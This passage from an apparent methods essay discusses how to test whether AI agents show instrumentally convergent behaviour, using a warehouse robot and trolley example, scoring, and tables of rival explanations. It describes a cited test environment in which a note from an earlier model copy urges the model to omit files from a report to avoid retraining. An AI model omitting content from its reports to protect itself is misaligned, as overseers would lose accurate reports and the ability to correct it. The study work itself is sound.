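The best result an agent could achieve with its abilities is estimated from how well it does each part of the task separately. Suppose a random robot delivers 10 crates in the time available, and the tested robot delivers 25 but could deliver 30 given its abilities. Its score is (25 − 10)/(30 − 10), or 0.75. The score would be the same even if a perfect robot could deliver 60.

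Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on some tasks. For example, when models had to build a tower from blocks of unknown height, they measured each block fewer times than when measuring was the whole task. Newer models may do better, but a robot could also leave the trolley behind because it did not make full use of its abilities. The measure covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model could score well and still have other goals.

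Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. The warehouse test does not have to resolve this fully, because the experimenters only have to show that the robot's deliveries change when its assigned goal does. They should also exclude goals that the robot cannot affect because, as Rajcic and Søgaard point out, a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none behaves the same as one wandering at random.

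Agents that fail the check reduce the sample. If 5 of 29 agents turn out not to pursue their assigned goals, the experimenters cannot reject the hypothesis even if the other 24 all fetch the trolley, because 0.9²⁴ is 0.08. The experimenters could draw replacements, but the result would then apply only to goals that they can successfully give to an agent.

### Giving the test to a language model

For a language model, the wording of the task is part of the environment. Kroiz and Singh recommend five principles for designing environments to study a model's motives, and suggest a way to check each one.

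| Principle | What to check | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain causes | Does the model's reasoning immediately suggest one explanation? | Try several models first and read their reasoning |
| Surprise | Do well-known habits of models already predict the behaviour? | Use a plain trolley instead of a key or treasure |
| Clear user intent | Does clarifying the priorities remove the behaviour? | Say that speed matters and that the robot may use the equipment |
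| No implicit nudges | Does the environment supply both an action and a reason for it? | Leave out any note that recommends the trolley |
| Realism | Could this really happen? | Use an ordinary delivery job |

Their first two principles are mainly for choosing cases worth investigating, and matter less when the experimenters have stated a prediction in advance. The other three help exclude rival explanations. In one of Kroiz and Singh's environments, a model had to report on all the files in a directory. One file contained a message from an earlier copy of the model, which warned that reporting certain files would lead to retraining and told the model to leave them out. If the model left them out, nobody could tell whether it was protecting itself or following the suggestion.

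Telling the model that it may use the trolley makes the permission clear, but also draws attention to the trolley and may nudge the model towards using it. The experimenters could instead list the trolley among several permitted items, most of them useless for the job, and use the same list in every condition.

### Reading the results

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies. Every row except the one about limited ability describes agents able to find the best plan.

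| Explanation | Useful trolley | Useless trolley | Trolley harms the goal | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent behaviour | Taken for nearly all goals | Left | Left | Agents of greater ability take it for more of the goals |
| Goal-dependent behaviour | Taken only for certain goals | Left | Left | The same goals favour it when the experiment is repeated |
| Built-in drive | Taken for nearly all goals | Often taken | Often taken if the drive is strong | Changing the goal makes little difference |
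| Limited ability | Left, although the solver takes it | Left | Left | More foresight or practice changes the result |
| Effect of the environment | Taken for most goals at one distance and few at another | Left | Left | The solver's choices change in the same way |
| Random choice | Same as the random chooser | Same as the random chooser | Same as the random chooser | The agent fails the check on its assigned goal |

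Real results may combine several rows. In Arghal and colleagues' mazes, for example, the model collected the key far more often when it was useful, but still sometimes collected it when it was useless. Convergence and the environment can also both affect the result. With 1 to 40 crates, X is convergent when the trolley is 6 steps away but not when it is 20 steps away, so any claim of convergence has to state the distance.

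### Goals outside the range

Even with 10,000 goals, we would learn only about the range the experimenters drew them from. All the goals in the warehouse reward speed. A robot whose goal did not depend on speed would have no reason to prefer the trolley, and one with the goal of keeping the trolley in its place would have a reason to leave it. The test cannot show how common such goals are among the agents people will build.

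A language model may treat all 180 prompts as one goal, as it may with the seven jobs. Training separate agents on different reward functions would reduce this problem, but somebody would still have to choose the range of reward functions.

The test also doesn't show what the same agents would do in other environments. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive theoretical limits on how well anyone can predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment from its past behaviour, even assuming that a model of the world guides its actions. The robot's choices with a free trolley give little indication of whether it would take one that another robot was using, so the experimenters would have to test that separately, as a different X.
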